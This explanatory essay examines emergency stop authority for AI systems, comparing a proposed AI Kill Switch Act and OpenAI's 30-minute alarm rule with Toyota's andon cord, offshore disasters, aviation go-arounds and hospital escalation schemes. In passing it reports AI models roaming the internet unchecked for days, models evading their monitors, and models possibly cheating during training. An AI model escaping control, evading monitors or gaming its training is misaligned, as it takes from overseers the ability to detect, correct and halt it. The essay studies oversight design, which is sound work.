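Frazier and his co-author Lisa Klaassen object that lawmakers' plans for kill switches are dangerously vague, and the AI Kill Switch Act only partly meets that objection. The bill is fairly clear about who would act, since it names the secretary. What the secretary could shut off depends partly on definitions the department would rewrite every year. The bill is vaguest about what would justify a halt, because loss of control could mean almost anything.

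The CyberScoop article similarly objects that the bill would leave CISA too much discretion over what counts as a frontier risk. It also argues that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. It warns that compulsory shutdown controls could create new weaknesses, presumably because an attacker who seized one could switch off a service that many people rely on. It also warns that Europeans would see the law as proof that Washington could turn off American technology whenever it liked, which the June order had already given them some reason to believe.

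Supporters reply that the government currently has no adequate way to respond. ControlAI imagines a regulator who receives evidence of an imminent emergency and needs to stop several companies' systems at once, which no single company could do, however good its internal rules. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an August article on the website of the bill's sponsor, Congressman Ted Lieu, points out that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, and argues that a person who did the same would have committed a felony. The sponsors can also say that the bill favours measured responses, since Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes systems that companies could throttle or suspend as well as shut down.

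The supporters are right that somebody outside the companies needs this power. Anthropic agreed in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The June order also weakens the case for having no law, because officials shut down two models without one, didn't publish their reasons, and left specialists to guess at their legal theory. But a vague statute would fix only part of this. The secretary could still act on a loose definition, and the bill exempts from public records requests the non-public information that companies submit.

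Lawmakers also disagree about how much to leave to the states. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would accept a national minimum but oppose a federal law that stopped states from exceeding it. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would have barred new state rules on audits and incident reporting, but one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that keeps the more protective state laws. An emergency halt makes more sense as a national decision, because a model serves every state from the same computers and fifty governors could issue conflicting orders.

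Whichever department decides will need technical advice from people with no stake in the outcome. Days before the June order, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model when an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. In an emergency there may be no time for an assessment before the halt, but independent testers could still examine the evidence afterwards. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, they could report within the five days the secretary has to answer a company's petition.

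## How does the andon cord work, and why do workers pull it?

Executives or officials ordered most of the halts described so far, and those halts were rare. On Toyota's assembly lines, workers signal for a stop thousands of times a week by pulling the andon cord, a rope that runs above the line. The cord is probably the best-known example of a company giving its most junior staff the authority to stop work.

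Pulling the andon cord calls the team leader, and the line stops only if they can't resolve the problem in time. In the popular version, which Toyota itself sometimes repeats, any worker can instantly halt the whole factory. Toyota Europe's *Toyota Production System* says "the entire production stops" when someone pulls the cord, and Toyota UK's *Andon* says a pull automatically halts production. When a reader of *Andon* pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant called the cord an alert rather than a line stop, the company explained the sequence and said both descriptions were essentially correct.

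### From the pull to the stop

Suppose a worker finds that a seat belt won't screw into place properly.

1. She pulls the cord. The number of her workstation lights up on an overhead board (the andon, from the Japanese word for a paper lantern), and a tune plays.
2. Her team leader sees the number and goes straight to her.
3. Meanwhile, the line carries the car on towards a fixed position, which marks the end of one work cycle.
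4. If the two of them fix the belt before the car gets there, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
5. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position and stays there until they have dealt with the problem.

The leader may have only 5 to 30 seconds to respond, according to a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier that Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) summarises. A 1992 Toyota booklet gives two reasons for letting the line run on, according to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). The delay gives the supervisor time to help, and it keeps the workstations in step if the line does stop. At the fixed position, everyone else is between tasks, so nobody has to leave a bolt half tightened and remember it later. The furniture wholesaler's agent had no similar point where it could stop between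 tasks.

The stop also affects only part of the line at first. *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, Flinchbaugh's teaching case for MIT students, describes a line divided into segments of 20 to 40 workstations, with a small stock of part-built cars between segments. When one segment stops, the next works through that stock. Liker and Meier put the total stock at no more than about ten minutes' work, so a long stop will still spread to other segments.

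Even a short stop delays production, because workers in the stopped segment restart one after another, like cars at a green light. Toyota therefore prefers to fix the problem while the line is running.

A pull is therefore a request for help, and the line stops by default if the help doesn't work. This takes a lot of pressure off the worker, because she can ask someone to look at a stiff screw without having to decide whether it justifies stopping 30 colleagues.

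### How many pulls, and how many stops?

Counts of cord pulls vary widely. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* quotes a virtual tour of Toyota's Kentucky plant that put the average at 5,000 a day, or two and a half for each of the 2,000 vehicles the plant made. The BBC reported in 2007 that workers at the same plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, less than a tenth as often. The two figures may cover different lines or years.

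The best figure for actual stops comes from Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study of the Kentucky plant. Using Mishina's data, Flinchbaugh assumes that workers complete 550 jobs for every pull that ends in a stop. This figure probably applies to a single workstation, since Flinchbaugh's model accounts for the number of workstations in a segment separately. If so, at the model's pace of about 100 seconds a job, each worker would cause a stop roughly once every two shifts, so a segment of 33 workstations would stop about every half-hour.

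A worker who pulls the cord rarely causes a full stop, but the line as a whole still stops fairly often. The stocks between segments keep many of these stops from spreading, and the factory in Flinchbaugh's model still produces cars for 92% of the available time.

Management writers often repeat the BBC article's comparison of two plants. Toyota's Kentucky workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC blamed "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), since updated, adds Liker's account. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and created team leaders who were free to answer the cord. Then its finance department compared the plant with a similar truck plant without them, and warned that the role would be cut unless its value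 was proven. Liker believes Ford's approach would have worked with more time, though he admits he can't prove it.

Ford's workers were almost certainly letting faults pass, because a new truck plant is very unlikely to have only two problems a week. The exact ratio between the plants deserves little weight. It was more than ten thousand to one if the virtual tour was right about Toyota, and the figures aren't adjusted for how many people worked at each plant.

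They had the equipment to do otherwise. Ford had used something similar long before. *Stop ropes and Andons at Ford's River Rouge Plant in 1931* (Baudin, 2013) quotes a book on Ford's methods that describes stop ropes, a siren to warn of a restart, and an operator who recorded the place and length of every stoppage.

### The workers whom Toyota didn't trust at first

New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI) is a better test of whether workers can learn to use the cord. General Motors (GM) and Toyota set it up as a joint venture in Fremont, California, in a plant that GM had closed in 1982. The old plant was among GM's worst for quality and productivity. When it closed, it had more than 700 unresolved grievances, and about a quarter of its workers were absent at any time. Toyota ran the new plant, which began production in 1984. *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’* (Adler, 1992) reports that about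 85% of the hourly workers hired in the first 20 months had worked at the old one.

GM had not allowed these workers to stop the line. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) records that Toyota's managers had "heavy arguments" about giving them a cord. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, recalled, "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest." Toyota installed it anyway, and the line stopped if the worker and the team leader couldn't solve a problem within 60 seconds. A 1987 management document, quoted in Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026), gave every employee "the authority to stop the line" if a problem could not be corrected immediately.

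The cord came with many other changes. Workers joined teams of about half a dozen, each with a leader who could fill in at any of the team's jobs. They received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, when a typical American car worker was lucky to get 40 hours in the first year. Under their contract, the company had to cut managers' pay and take back work from outside contractors before it laid anyone off.

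The company soon had to keep that promise, because its first car sold poorly and in 1988 the plant was running at less than 60% of capacity. It laid nobody off, and instead gave surplus workers training or put them on improvement projects. The promise matters for the cord because a worker who reveals that a job is badly organised might otherwise fear that fixing it will put a colleague out of work.

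Adler's interviews also show how little GM had trusted the same workers. Bill Borton, who managed NUMMI's stamping department, told him about a worker who suggested colour-coding the light switches. Borton said GM wouldn't even have let workers near the circuit breakers, for fear of sabotage.

Within two years, NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, with absenteeism of around 2.5%. The cord can't explain all of this, because Toyota had also changed the management, the product and the way people worked, and had put applicants through a three-day assessment. Workers also had strong reasons to cooperate, since other local factories with similar wages had closed. Still, given how productive the plant was, workers probably didn't keep stopping the line to rest, as Higashi had feared they would.

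Critics on the left thought the cord helped managers find out how hard they could push people. Against the Current (1989) called the system "management by stress". In its account, managers did not want a board full of green lights, because that meant the line could go faster. They could speed it up until yellow and red lights showed where workers were struggling, then adjust those jobs and start again.

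Adler found general agreement that people worked harder at NUMMI than they had for GM. But nobody he interviewed disputed that workers preferred the new plant, and even its critics mostly wanted Toyota's system run better, not scrapped. He interviewed only a few people, but he sought out dissenters, including two who declined his offer of pseudonyms because management already knew their views.

### Why was it hard for GM to copy?

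GM had joined the venture partly to learn Toyota's methods, but competition regulators limited how many of its staff could work at NUMMI. It sent 16 managers for about three years each and arranged short tours for others. A visitor on a tour can see the cord and the board of lights, but is less likely to notice the contract clause on layoffs, or that the team leader is deliberately left enough free time to come quickly when a worker pulls the cord.

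Those parts were also harder to move to another plant. GM's old Fremont contract divided production work into more than 80 job classifications, whereas NUMMI had one. Under the old contract, a leader who tightened a colleague's screw might have been doing somebody else's job. GM would have had to renegotiate such rules, pay for the extra leaders and persuade managers to accept stops before it saw any benefit.

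This American Life's *NUMMI 2015* (2015), a radio documentary first made in 2010, asks why GM couldn't learn faster. Lean Blog's *Throwback Thursday This American Life on NUMMI Lessons* (2015) objects that GM did learn many of the lessons, but better factories could not save a company whose market share had fallen from 50% to just over 20%. GM's bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that it failed to copy the cord. Labor Notes, a labour publication, dismissed as myth most of the documentary's story of a bad plant transformed by teamwork and respect. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) argues that the old reluctance to stop the line survives in parts of the industry.

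### What makes people pull it

According to Lean Blog's *The Toyota Way*, Fujio Cho of Toyota said his biggest surprise in Kentucky was that workers were afraid to pull the cord. Much of the advice on overcoming this fear comes from consultants who sell Toyota's methods. It is based on experience rather than experiments, but it fits what happened at NUMMI and Dearborn.

The cord probably depends most on somebody coming quickly when a worker pulls it. Taiichi Ohno, one of the main creators of Toyota's system, expected leaders to start moving as soon as the light flashed, which they can do only if they have time. In Flinchbaugh's description, each leader supports 6 to 10 workers, and a leader who is covering for an absent worker can't easily leave. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes companies that install the cord but keep their supervisors busy with reports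 and meetings. Workers there stop pulling the cord, even though the light still works. One hospital's version sent the alarm to an email inbox or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

People also need to know that pulling the cord won't get them into trouble. Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* suggests that a Toyota worker who moved to another company might never pull a cord again after the first time someone yelled at her for it. It also warns of a "futility factor", in which people feel safe speaking up but stop bothering because nothing changes. Workers who pull the cord every day for the same badly fitting part, and never see it fixed, will eventually stop pulling the cord and hit the part harder to make it fit.

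Most stops are small, and a pull usually doesn't delay the line at all, so the leader has little reason to be angry about a needless one and Toyota can tolerate many false alarms. The system would be much harder to sustain if every pull stopped the whole factory for an hour.

### Does OpenAI have an andon cord?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious agents resembles Toyota's sequence. Both are default stops that begin with an alarm.

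| | Toyota's line | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what raises the alarm | A worker or a machine sensor | Automated monitors |
| Who responds | A team leader a few steps away | Safety, security and research staff, whom the system pages |
| Time allowed | Usually under a minute | 30 minutes from the page |
| What lets the work continue | A solution to the problem | Proof that the alarm was false |
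| What can happen in the meantime | The car reaches the end of one workstation | The agent may take many more actions |

OpenAI has a stricter rule for letting work continue. A Toyota leader who finds a real fault can fix it and keep the line running, but OpenAI's responders have to show that there was no real problem. This makes sense because someone who has closed one gap in a network can't be sure that the agent hasn't found another.

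But Toyota's delay is much safer, because a car with a loose seat belt moves a few metres and stays in the building, whereas an agent can send stolen passwords to a stranger well within half an hour. A system more like the cord would limit the agent as soon as the alarm sounded, perhaps by cutting off its internet access, and leave the 30 minutes for deciding whether to stop it altogether.

Toyota traces its system to an 1896 loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. The company also gave workers a cord, because people notice things that sensors miss. AI companies have done less to give their employees an equivalent. An Anthropic employee's report of a suspected breach, for example, doesn't set a deadline after which work stops automatically if nobody has responded.

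In training, the natural equivalent of the fixed position is the moment just after a checkpoint. But waiting for it would be unwise if the system were already doing serious damage. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a machine needs an emergency stop because she can't wait another 30 seconds for the machine to stop.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A car worker repeats the same job about once a minute. NUMMI's teams broke each job into individual gestures and wrote down the best sequence, so everyone knew what normal work looked like. The team leader had usually done the job too, so could judge a problem almost at a glance. By contrast, an engineer monitoring the training of a new AI model may see something nobody has seen before. If the model suddenly gets much better at a task, it may have learned a new skill or found a way to cheat, and it could take days to work out which.

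The fault may also be hard to see because the model is hiding it, which a loose seat belt can't do. Some AI models can evade their monitors, and OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra can. People can only report what they notice, so giving more of them a cord does little about a fault that none of them can see.

Another limit of the andon cord is that it can miss design faults. A worker who fits a badly designed pedal exactly as instructed has no reason to pull the cord, and the fault appears only when a customer is driving the car. In August 2009, someone in a speeding Lexus, made by Toyota, called the emergency services to say that the accelerator was stuck, shortly before a fatal crash. Quality Digest's *The Invisible Andon Cord* (2014) uses the case to ask who is responsible for stopping a problem before production begins.

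Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, eventually stopped production of eight models at five North American plants because their accelerator pedals could stick. "I pulled the andon cord for our company," he wrote in a newspaper article quoted in The Systems Thinker. By then, the company also had to repair cars it had already sold. Similarly, every stage of an AI model's training can go to plan and the model can still have a dangerous fault that appears only once customers use it. The developer can withdraw a model from its own servers faster than Toyota can recall a car, but it can't undo what the model has already done.

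The cord fits routine agent work much better. The furniture wholesaler's agent repeats one task, and the sales manager can recognise a mistake in it. She could press a button that makes the agent finish with the current customer and wait while the administrator comes to look.

A team training frontier models could still copy the quick response and the lack of blame, but it would get less practice. Toyota's leaders respond to cord pulls many times a week, mostly over trivial problems, so they know what to do when a serious one occurs. A team that gets only a few serious alarms a year would have to practise with drills.

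## Why do people who are allowed to stop hold back?

Toyota's workers pull the cord because help comes quickly and nobody shouts at them. In other workplaces, people who were allowed to stop something dangerous have often carried on, including trained professionals whose own lives were at risk. Some were waiting for permission, and others had nearly finished the job or didn't want to bypass a superior. Most of the evidence comes from oil platforms, cockpits and hospital wards.

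### Waiting for permission

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, run by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded at about 22:00, and 167 people died.

Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil to shore through a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. An emergency valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the other two could flow backwards into the fire. Both platforms kept pumping. Macleod and Richardson (2018) report in *Piper Alpha* that Tartan began its oil shutdown at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00, up to an hour after the first explosion.

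Steve Rae, an electrician who survived the Piper Alpha fire, said the manager of the Claymore platform was waiting for permission from Occidental's emergency control centre on shore. He was speaking at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018). Texaco ran the Tartan platform, but Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* reports that the crews of both Claymore and Tartan could see the fire and did not feel empowered to stop production without instructions from shore.

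An installation manager is the most senior person on a platform, so probably no one on board had more authority to stop. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found both managers "ill-prepared" for an emergency on a connected platform. They had never practised one together, and the procedures linking the three platforms depended on communication between them, which the first explosion cut off with Piper Alpha almost at once.

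The managers also had a commercial reason to hesitate. At its peak, Piper Alpha alone produced oil worth $5 million a day, according to Rae, and that summer Occidental kept it running through maintenance that would normally have shut it down for weeks. A manager who stopped production on his own initiative would have given up his employer's income because of a fire on another platform.

An earlier stop might not have saved Piper Alpha. Macleod and Richardson think that nobody could have emptied the gas pipelines in time, but that shutting the oil lines would probably have helped, because burning oil was heating the gas lines. They think the platform was doomed once the first gas line burst, at about 22:20. To prevent the burst, the managers would have had to act within 20 minutes, with poor information and no contact with Piper Alpha. They could have done so only if they already knew they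 should stop first and ask afterwards.

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had a similar problem in April 2010, this time in a single room. Gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico had exploded on the rig, which was still attached to the well. An emergency disconnect system was supposed to seal the well and release the rig. AwesomeStories, a history website, reproduces an account of what happened on the bridge:

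1. Steve Bertone, the rig's chief engineer, saw the subsea engineer Christopher Pleasant standing at the disconnect panel and asked if he had used it. Pleasant replied that he needed permission.
2. Bertone asked Daun Winslow, a senior employee of the rig's owner, Transocean. Winslow said yes.
3. Somebody shouted that Pleasant could not disconnect without the approval of the offshore installation manager.
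4. The installation manager, Jimmy Harrell, reached the bridge and gave the order.

The man at the panel therefore thought he needed permission, and at least one other person thought a senior manager's permission wasn't enough. The rig also had two people in charge. Harrell commanded while it was attached to the well, and the captain commanded when it was under way or in an emergency. The Coast Guard's investigators chose to study this dual command almost immediately, according to Ships and Oil's *Deepwater Horizon Part 3*. They found that even the captain had asked Harrell for permission to disconnect.

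The delay may have made no difference. A forensic report on the equipment concluded that the disconnect sequence never started, probably because the first explosion had cut communication with the machinery on the seabed. Bud's Offshore Energy's *More on the Deepwater Horizon BOP failure* (2011) suggests the report may have been too quick to dismiss the possibility that the sequence started and then broke off. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) concluded that the explosion had probably triggered a separate automatic system for sealing the well, and that this also failed. So the exchange on the bridge is good evidence of how people behave when authority is unclear, though it does little to show that a quicker decision would have saved the rig.

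Stopping can also make things worse, and then hesitation is harder to criticise. The Coast Guard faulted the Deepwater Horizon crew for not shutting down engines that might have ignited the gas. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* replies that shutting them down would probably have stopped the fire pump too, when the crew could not move the rig away from the well.

### Carrying on with the landing

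Airline pilots can abandon a landing without asking anyone. An approach is "stable" when the aircraft is at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. Airlines require this by a set height, usually 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach isn't stable by then, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Either pilot can normally call for a go-around, and airlines generally promise not to punish anyone for it.

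Pilots almost never follow the rule to abandon a landing and go around when their approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in the final report of the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, put unstable approaches at about 3.5 to 4% of all approaches and found that crews went around in only about 3% of those. The Foundation estimated that better go-around decisions could prevent more than half of all airline accidents. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every additional go-around would have ended well.

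To find out why, the Foundation commissioned a survey in which more than 2,000 pilots recalled an unstable approach they had flown. *Why Are Go-Around Policies Ineffective?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) describes the results. Compared with pilots who had gone around, those who had landed remembered seeing less risk and talking less with the other pilot about how the approach was going. They were more likely to think the airline's criteria were unrealistic, and few expected managers to do anything about a breach.

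The pilots who answered were volunteers, and they already knew how their flights had ended. Someone who has landed safely will probably remember the approach as less risky than it felt at the time. The explanation still makes sense, because an unstable approach nearly always ends in a normal landing. A captain who has ignored the rule twenty times without trouble has some reason to think it is too strict. Each of those landings also got the passengers to the gate on time, while going around would have meant an announcement, extra fuel and perhaps a missed connection.

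Going around is also risky. Blajev and Curtis report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel. Pilots seldom practise the manoeuvre with all engines working, so it can surprise them. A pilot who decides to land may therefore be weighing the risk of landing against the risk of going around, though that alone does not easily explain the low compliance rate.

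The Foundation's remedies mostly aim to make the rule believable. It suggested treating the higher checkpoints as targets that prompt a correction, and requiring a go-around if the aircraft still isn't stable at 300 feet. The pilot who isn't flying would also call out deviations on the way down, so that the decision wouldn't come as a shock. These changes would probably raise compliance partly by reducing the number of approaches that break the rule, so higher compliance alone wouldn't prove that pilots had become more willing to stop.

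A plan in progress also affects how people read a warning. Lord Cullen told a 2018 safety conference in Aberdeen that people responsible for safety may prefer a harmless explanation of danger signs, Energy Voice reports. The pilot who thinks "we'll be stable in a moment" has found such an explanation, and is usually right.

### A right to stop work

Some workers hold back because they fear for their jobs. *Piper Alpha* (Tombs, 1990), a paper written before Cullen reported, cites evidence that North Sea workers were unwilling to raise safety problems in case it harmed their prospects in the industry. Only 37 of the 223 crew Tombs counted on the Piper Alpha platform were Occidental employees. The rest worked for contractors, whose workers tended to have weaker union protection. They had no formal right to "stop the job", as Norwegian offshore workers did.

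Some people stopped anyway. Tombs repeats a claim by Occidental's former loss prevention manager that two men smelled gas on the platform the day before the disaster, and that one of them, a welder, refused to light his torch. A safety officer eventually gave him permission to stop. But the press office said that the reports of gas went to a foreman and never reached the company's staff on shore. The welder's refusal protected him and perhaps his colleagues that day, but it didn't lead to an inquiry that might have protected people the next day. Tombs relied on newspaper accounts, and his evidence of fear is stronger than his evidence that a legal right would have removed it.

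Fear of reprisals was still common two decades later on Deepwater Horizon. A few weeks before the blowout, consultants surveyed Transocean's staff on shore and on four rigs, including Deepwater Horizon. About 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission on the spill. The question was about other people's fear, so the share who were afraid themselves may have been lower.

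A US federal regulation, 30 CFR 250.1930, now requires offshore operators to give everyone on a facility the authority and responsibility to stop work, or refuse a task, when there is an imminent risk or danger. They must be able to do so "without fear of reprisal", and anyone told to stop must comply immediately. The operator must explain this authority to new staff and review it at safety meetings. Work may restart only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is over, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

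The regulation would have settled the welder's case, but it depends on a worker recognising that danger is imminent. Lillian Espinoza-Gala, who spoke at the same National Academies workshop as Rae, pointed out that the Deepwater Horizon crew had misread the well. People who think a well is under control have no reason to use a right that applies only to imminent danger.

A similar right covers contractors at the US Department of Energy's sites, which include nuclear weapons plants and clean-up projects. The department's rule, 10 CFR 851.20, also forbids reprisals, but adds that workers must use the authority "in a justifiable and responsible manner". Managers may want that condition to discourage frivolous stops, but a worker who isn't sure whether to stop could read it as a warning that somebody will judge her afterwards.

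There is little good evidence that these rights lead people to stop work more often. Much of the research consists of interviews and surveys within single companies, and a count of stops is hard to interpret, since a site with few stops may be very safe or may have very frightened workers. The title of a 2018 study by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues describes the ordinary pressure: *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."* Workers who believe that nobody will sack them for stopping may still dislike leaving a job unfinished for the next shift.

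People can also be blamed for failing to stop, but they rarely are. Prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on Deepwater Horizon with manslaughter over the 11 deaths there, then dropped those charges in 2015. On most days the danger doesn't materialise, so a person who fails to stop usually faces no consequences, whereas a person who orders a needless stop usually faces some the same day, even if only an awkward conversation.

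### Calling the ward doctor first

Hospitals have some of the best data on hesitation, because nurses record when a patient meets the criteria for an emergency. Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, a group of intensive care staff who come to any ward when a patient's breathing, pulse, blood pressure or consciousness passes a set limit. A nurse can call the team directly, even if her only reason is that she is worried. The call interrupts the ward's usual treatment rather than stopping a machine, but the decision is much like the others because a junior person has to declare that the normal process isn't working.

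The MERIT trial, which Hillman, Chen and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005, randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams and 11 to carry on as before. Hospitals with the teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

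The hospitals had given staff authority, clear criteria and some training, but staff still left most of these patients to the usual doctors. The teams couldn't help patients they never saw, so the result does not show that the teams were useless. The trial also lasted only six months in each hospital, and some comparison hospitals already used their cardiac arrest teams in a similar way.

In *Nurses' attitudes to a medical emergency team service in a teaching hospital* (2006), Jones, Baldwin and colleagues surveyed 351 nurses at a Melbourne hospital about its emergency team. Of these nurses, 97% thought the team helped them manage unwell patients. Yet 72% would call the ward's covering doctor before the team, contrary to the hospital's rules. Only 2% held back because they feared criticism of their own care, and 10% because they feared someone would say the patient wasn't ill enough.

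Nurses may understate their fears in a survey run by their own hospital, and people don't always do what they say they would. Even so, the gap between 72% and 10% suggests that promising not to blame anyone would solve only part of the problem. Most of these nurses were acting out of ordinary courtesy, not fear, in telling the responsible doctor first. That is usually sensible, but it can delay help in an emergency. The survey also found that 81% would call the team if they couldn't reach that doctor, so many of them seem to have regarded the team as a backup.

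### Martha's Rule

England now lets patients and their families ask for such a review too. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after staff at King's College Hospital in London had not listened to her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, anyone worried that a patient is getting worse can phone the hospital's critical care team for an urgent review. The BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* explains that staff, including junior ones, can also call, and that the reviewers are independent of their own team.

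The Martha's Rule scheme began in 2024 at 143 hospitals. The BBC's *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success* reports 573 calls in the first two months, half of which led to a critical care review. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* records a total of 13,481 calls by March 2026, 72% of them from families and carers.

The health service counts how many calls concerned acute deterioration, meaning the patient really was getting rapidly worse, and how many led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Comparing the March totals with those in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025* shows roughly how the calls have changed.

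| Period | Calls | Acute deterioration | Transfer or other change in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to July 2025 | 5,583 | 41% | 19% |
| August 2025 to March 2026 | 7,898 | 26% | 18% |
| Whole period | 13,481 | 32% | 19% |

The second row is the March totals minus the July totals, so later corrections to the early data would affect it. The last column adds the two kinds of change that NHS England reports for calls about acute deterioration.

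As Martha's Rule grew, a smaller share of calls were about a rapidly worsening patient, as you would expect if people became more willing to call when they were unsure. But the share that changed a patient's treatment hardly moved, so by that measure the extra calls were about as useful as the earlier ones. By the end of 2025, calls had led to 446 potentially life-saving changes in treatment, according to NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026).

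About two-thirds of calls did not involve acute deterioration, but most of those raised other problems with treatment, communication or the coordination of care, so these figures don't give a rate of unfounded calls. For example, a daughter might call because nobody has explained her father's new medicine. That isn't an emergency, but she may well have found a mistake, so it would be wrong to count her call as either a false alarm or a life saved.

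Staff used the scheme much less than families did. They made 1,781 calls in the first 18 months, according to NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). That is fewer than one a month per hospital, even if only the original 143 hospitals had taken part. Of those calls, 61% identified acute deterioration, nearly twice the share for all calls. Nurses and doctors are better than families at recognising a very sick patient, which must explain some of the difference. They also have other ways to get help. But the high share can also mean that some staff hold back unless they are fairly sure the patient is deteriorating.

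The biggest weakness of this evidence is that it has no comparison group. An unknown number of patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later without a call. Hospital staff also judge which changes were potentially life-saving. Only about a third of the public had heard of the scheme by May 2026, so its callers may be unusually well informed or persistent. But the poorest fifth of patients accounted for 26.1% of the calls about acute deterioration and the richest fifth for 14.5%, so the scheme isn't serving mainly the well-off.

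Martha's Rule removes several of the obstacles that held back the managers, pilots and nurses. The caller doesn't need permission or proof, and someone outside the team that made the original plan comes to look. A mistaken call leads to an unnecessary review, which is much less disruptive than shutting down an oil platform. We can't tell from the totals which of these features matters most.

### Can training help?

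Training people to speak up may not make them more likely to do it. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to either a workshop on speaking up or a comparison group, then put them through a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. Those who had taken the workshop spoke up no more than the others. Afterwards, the anaesthetists said that uncertainty about the problem and their relationship with the colleague were among the things that had held them back.

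The study was small, and a single workshop is a weak way to change habits built over a career. Still, it suggests that knowing the right words is not the main difficulty. Joint exercises like those Cullen wanted for the North Sea are more promising, because people rehearse the actual decision with those whose permission they might otherwise seek. In hindsight, the inquiry judged that such training would have avoided much of the delay on Claymore and Tartan, but nobody could test this.

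The evidence for no-blame rules is also weak. Pilots have had them for years and still abandon the landing in only 3% of unstable approaches. Toyota's results are more encouraging, but its workers also had a leader who came within seconds. A promise not to punish people is probably necessary, since few will stop anything if they might lose their job for it, but it doesn't give a pilot a reason to abandon a landing that looks as if it will work.

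### Would AI staff stop?

No published study has measured how often employees of AI companies see a reason to halt something and hold back. The closest thing to direct evidence is the alarm of 27 June 2026, after which OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue. They had at least the authority to give advice, and a harmless explanation was available. Their behaviour looks more like the pilots' than the nurses', but this is one case, and OpenAI has not released their own account of it.

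There is better evidence that some staff have been afraid to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that some of them feared retaliation. Until May 2024, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this practice after the practice became public. Because the letter had only 13 signers, who chose to take part, it doesn't show how common the fear was. It was also about warning the public rather than stopping a run.

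California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees. It forbids developers of the largest models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but doesn't have to be right. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over her or power to investigate. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

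The biggest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and brief their directors every quarter. The updates could make people less likely to feel that their reports disappear, which is roughly what happened to the reports of gas on Piper Alpha.

The law has two large gaps here. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. Contractors, who made up most of the crew on Piper Alpha, probably don't either. Second, and more importantly, the law protects disclosure. Unlike the offshore regulation, it does not give anyone the authority to stop work, or require colleagues to obey a person who tries. An engineer who emails the head of safety about a training run is therefore much better protected than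 one who shuts it down before reporting it.

The causes of hesitation elsewhere probably apply to AI companies to different degrees. Unclear authority is the most plausible cause, since OpenAI was still promising clearer rules on it in August. A cloud host or deployer that could cut off a misbehaving agent may still wait for word from the company that built the model, as the manager of Claymore, one of the connected platforms, waited for word from shore.

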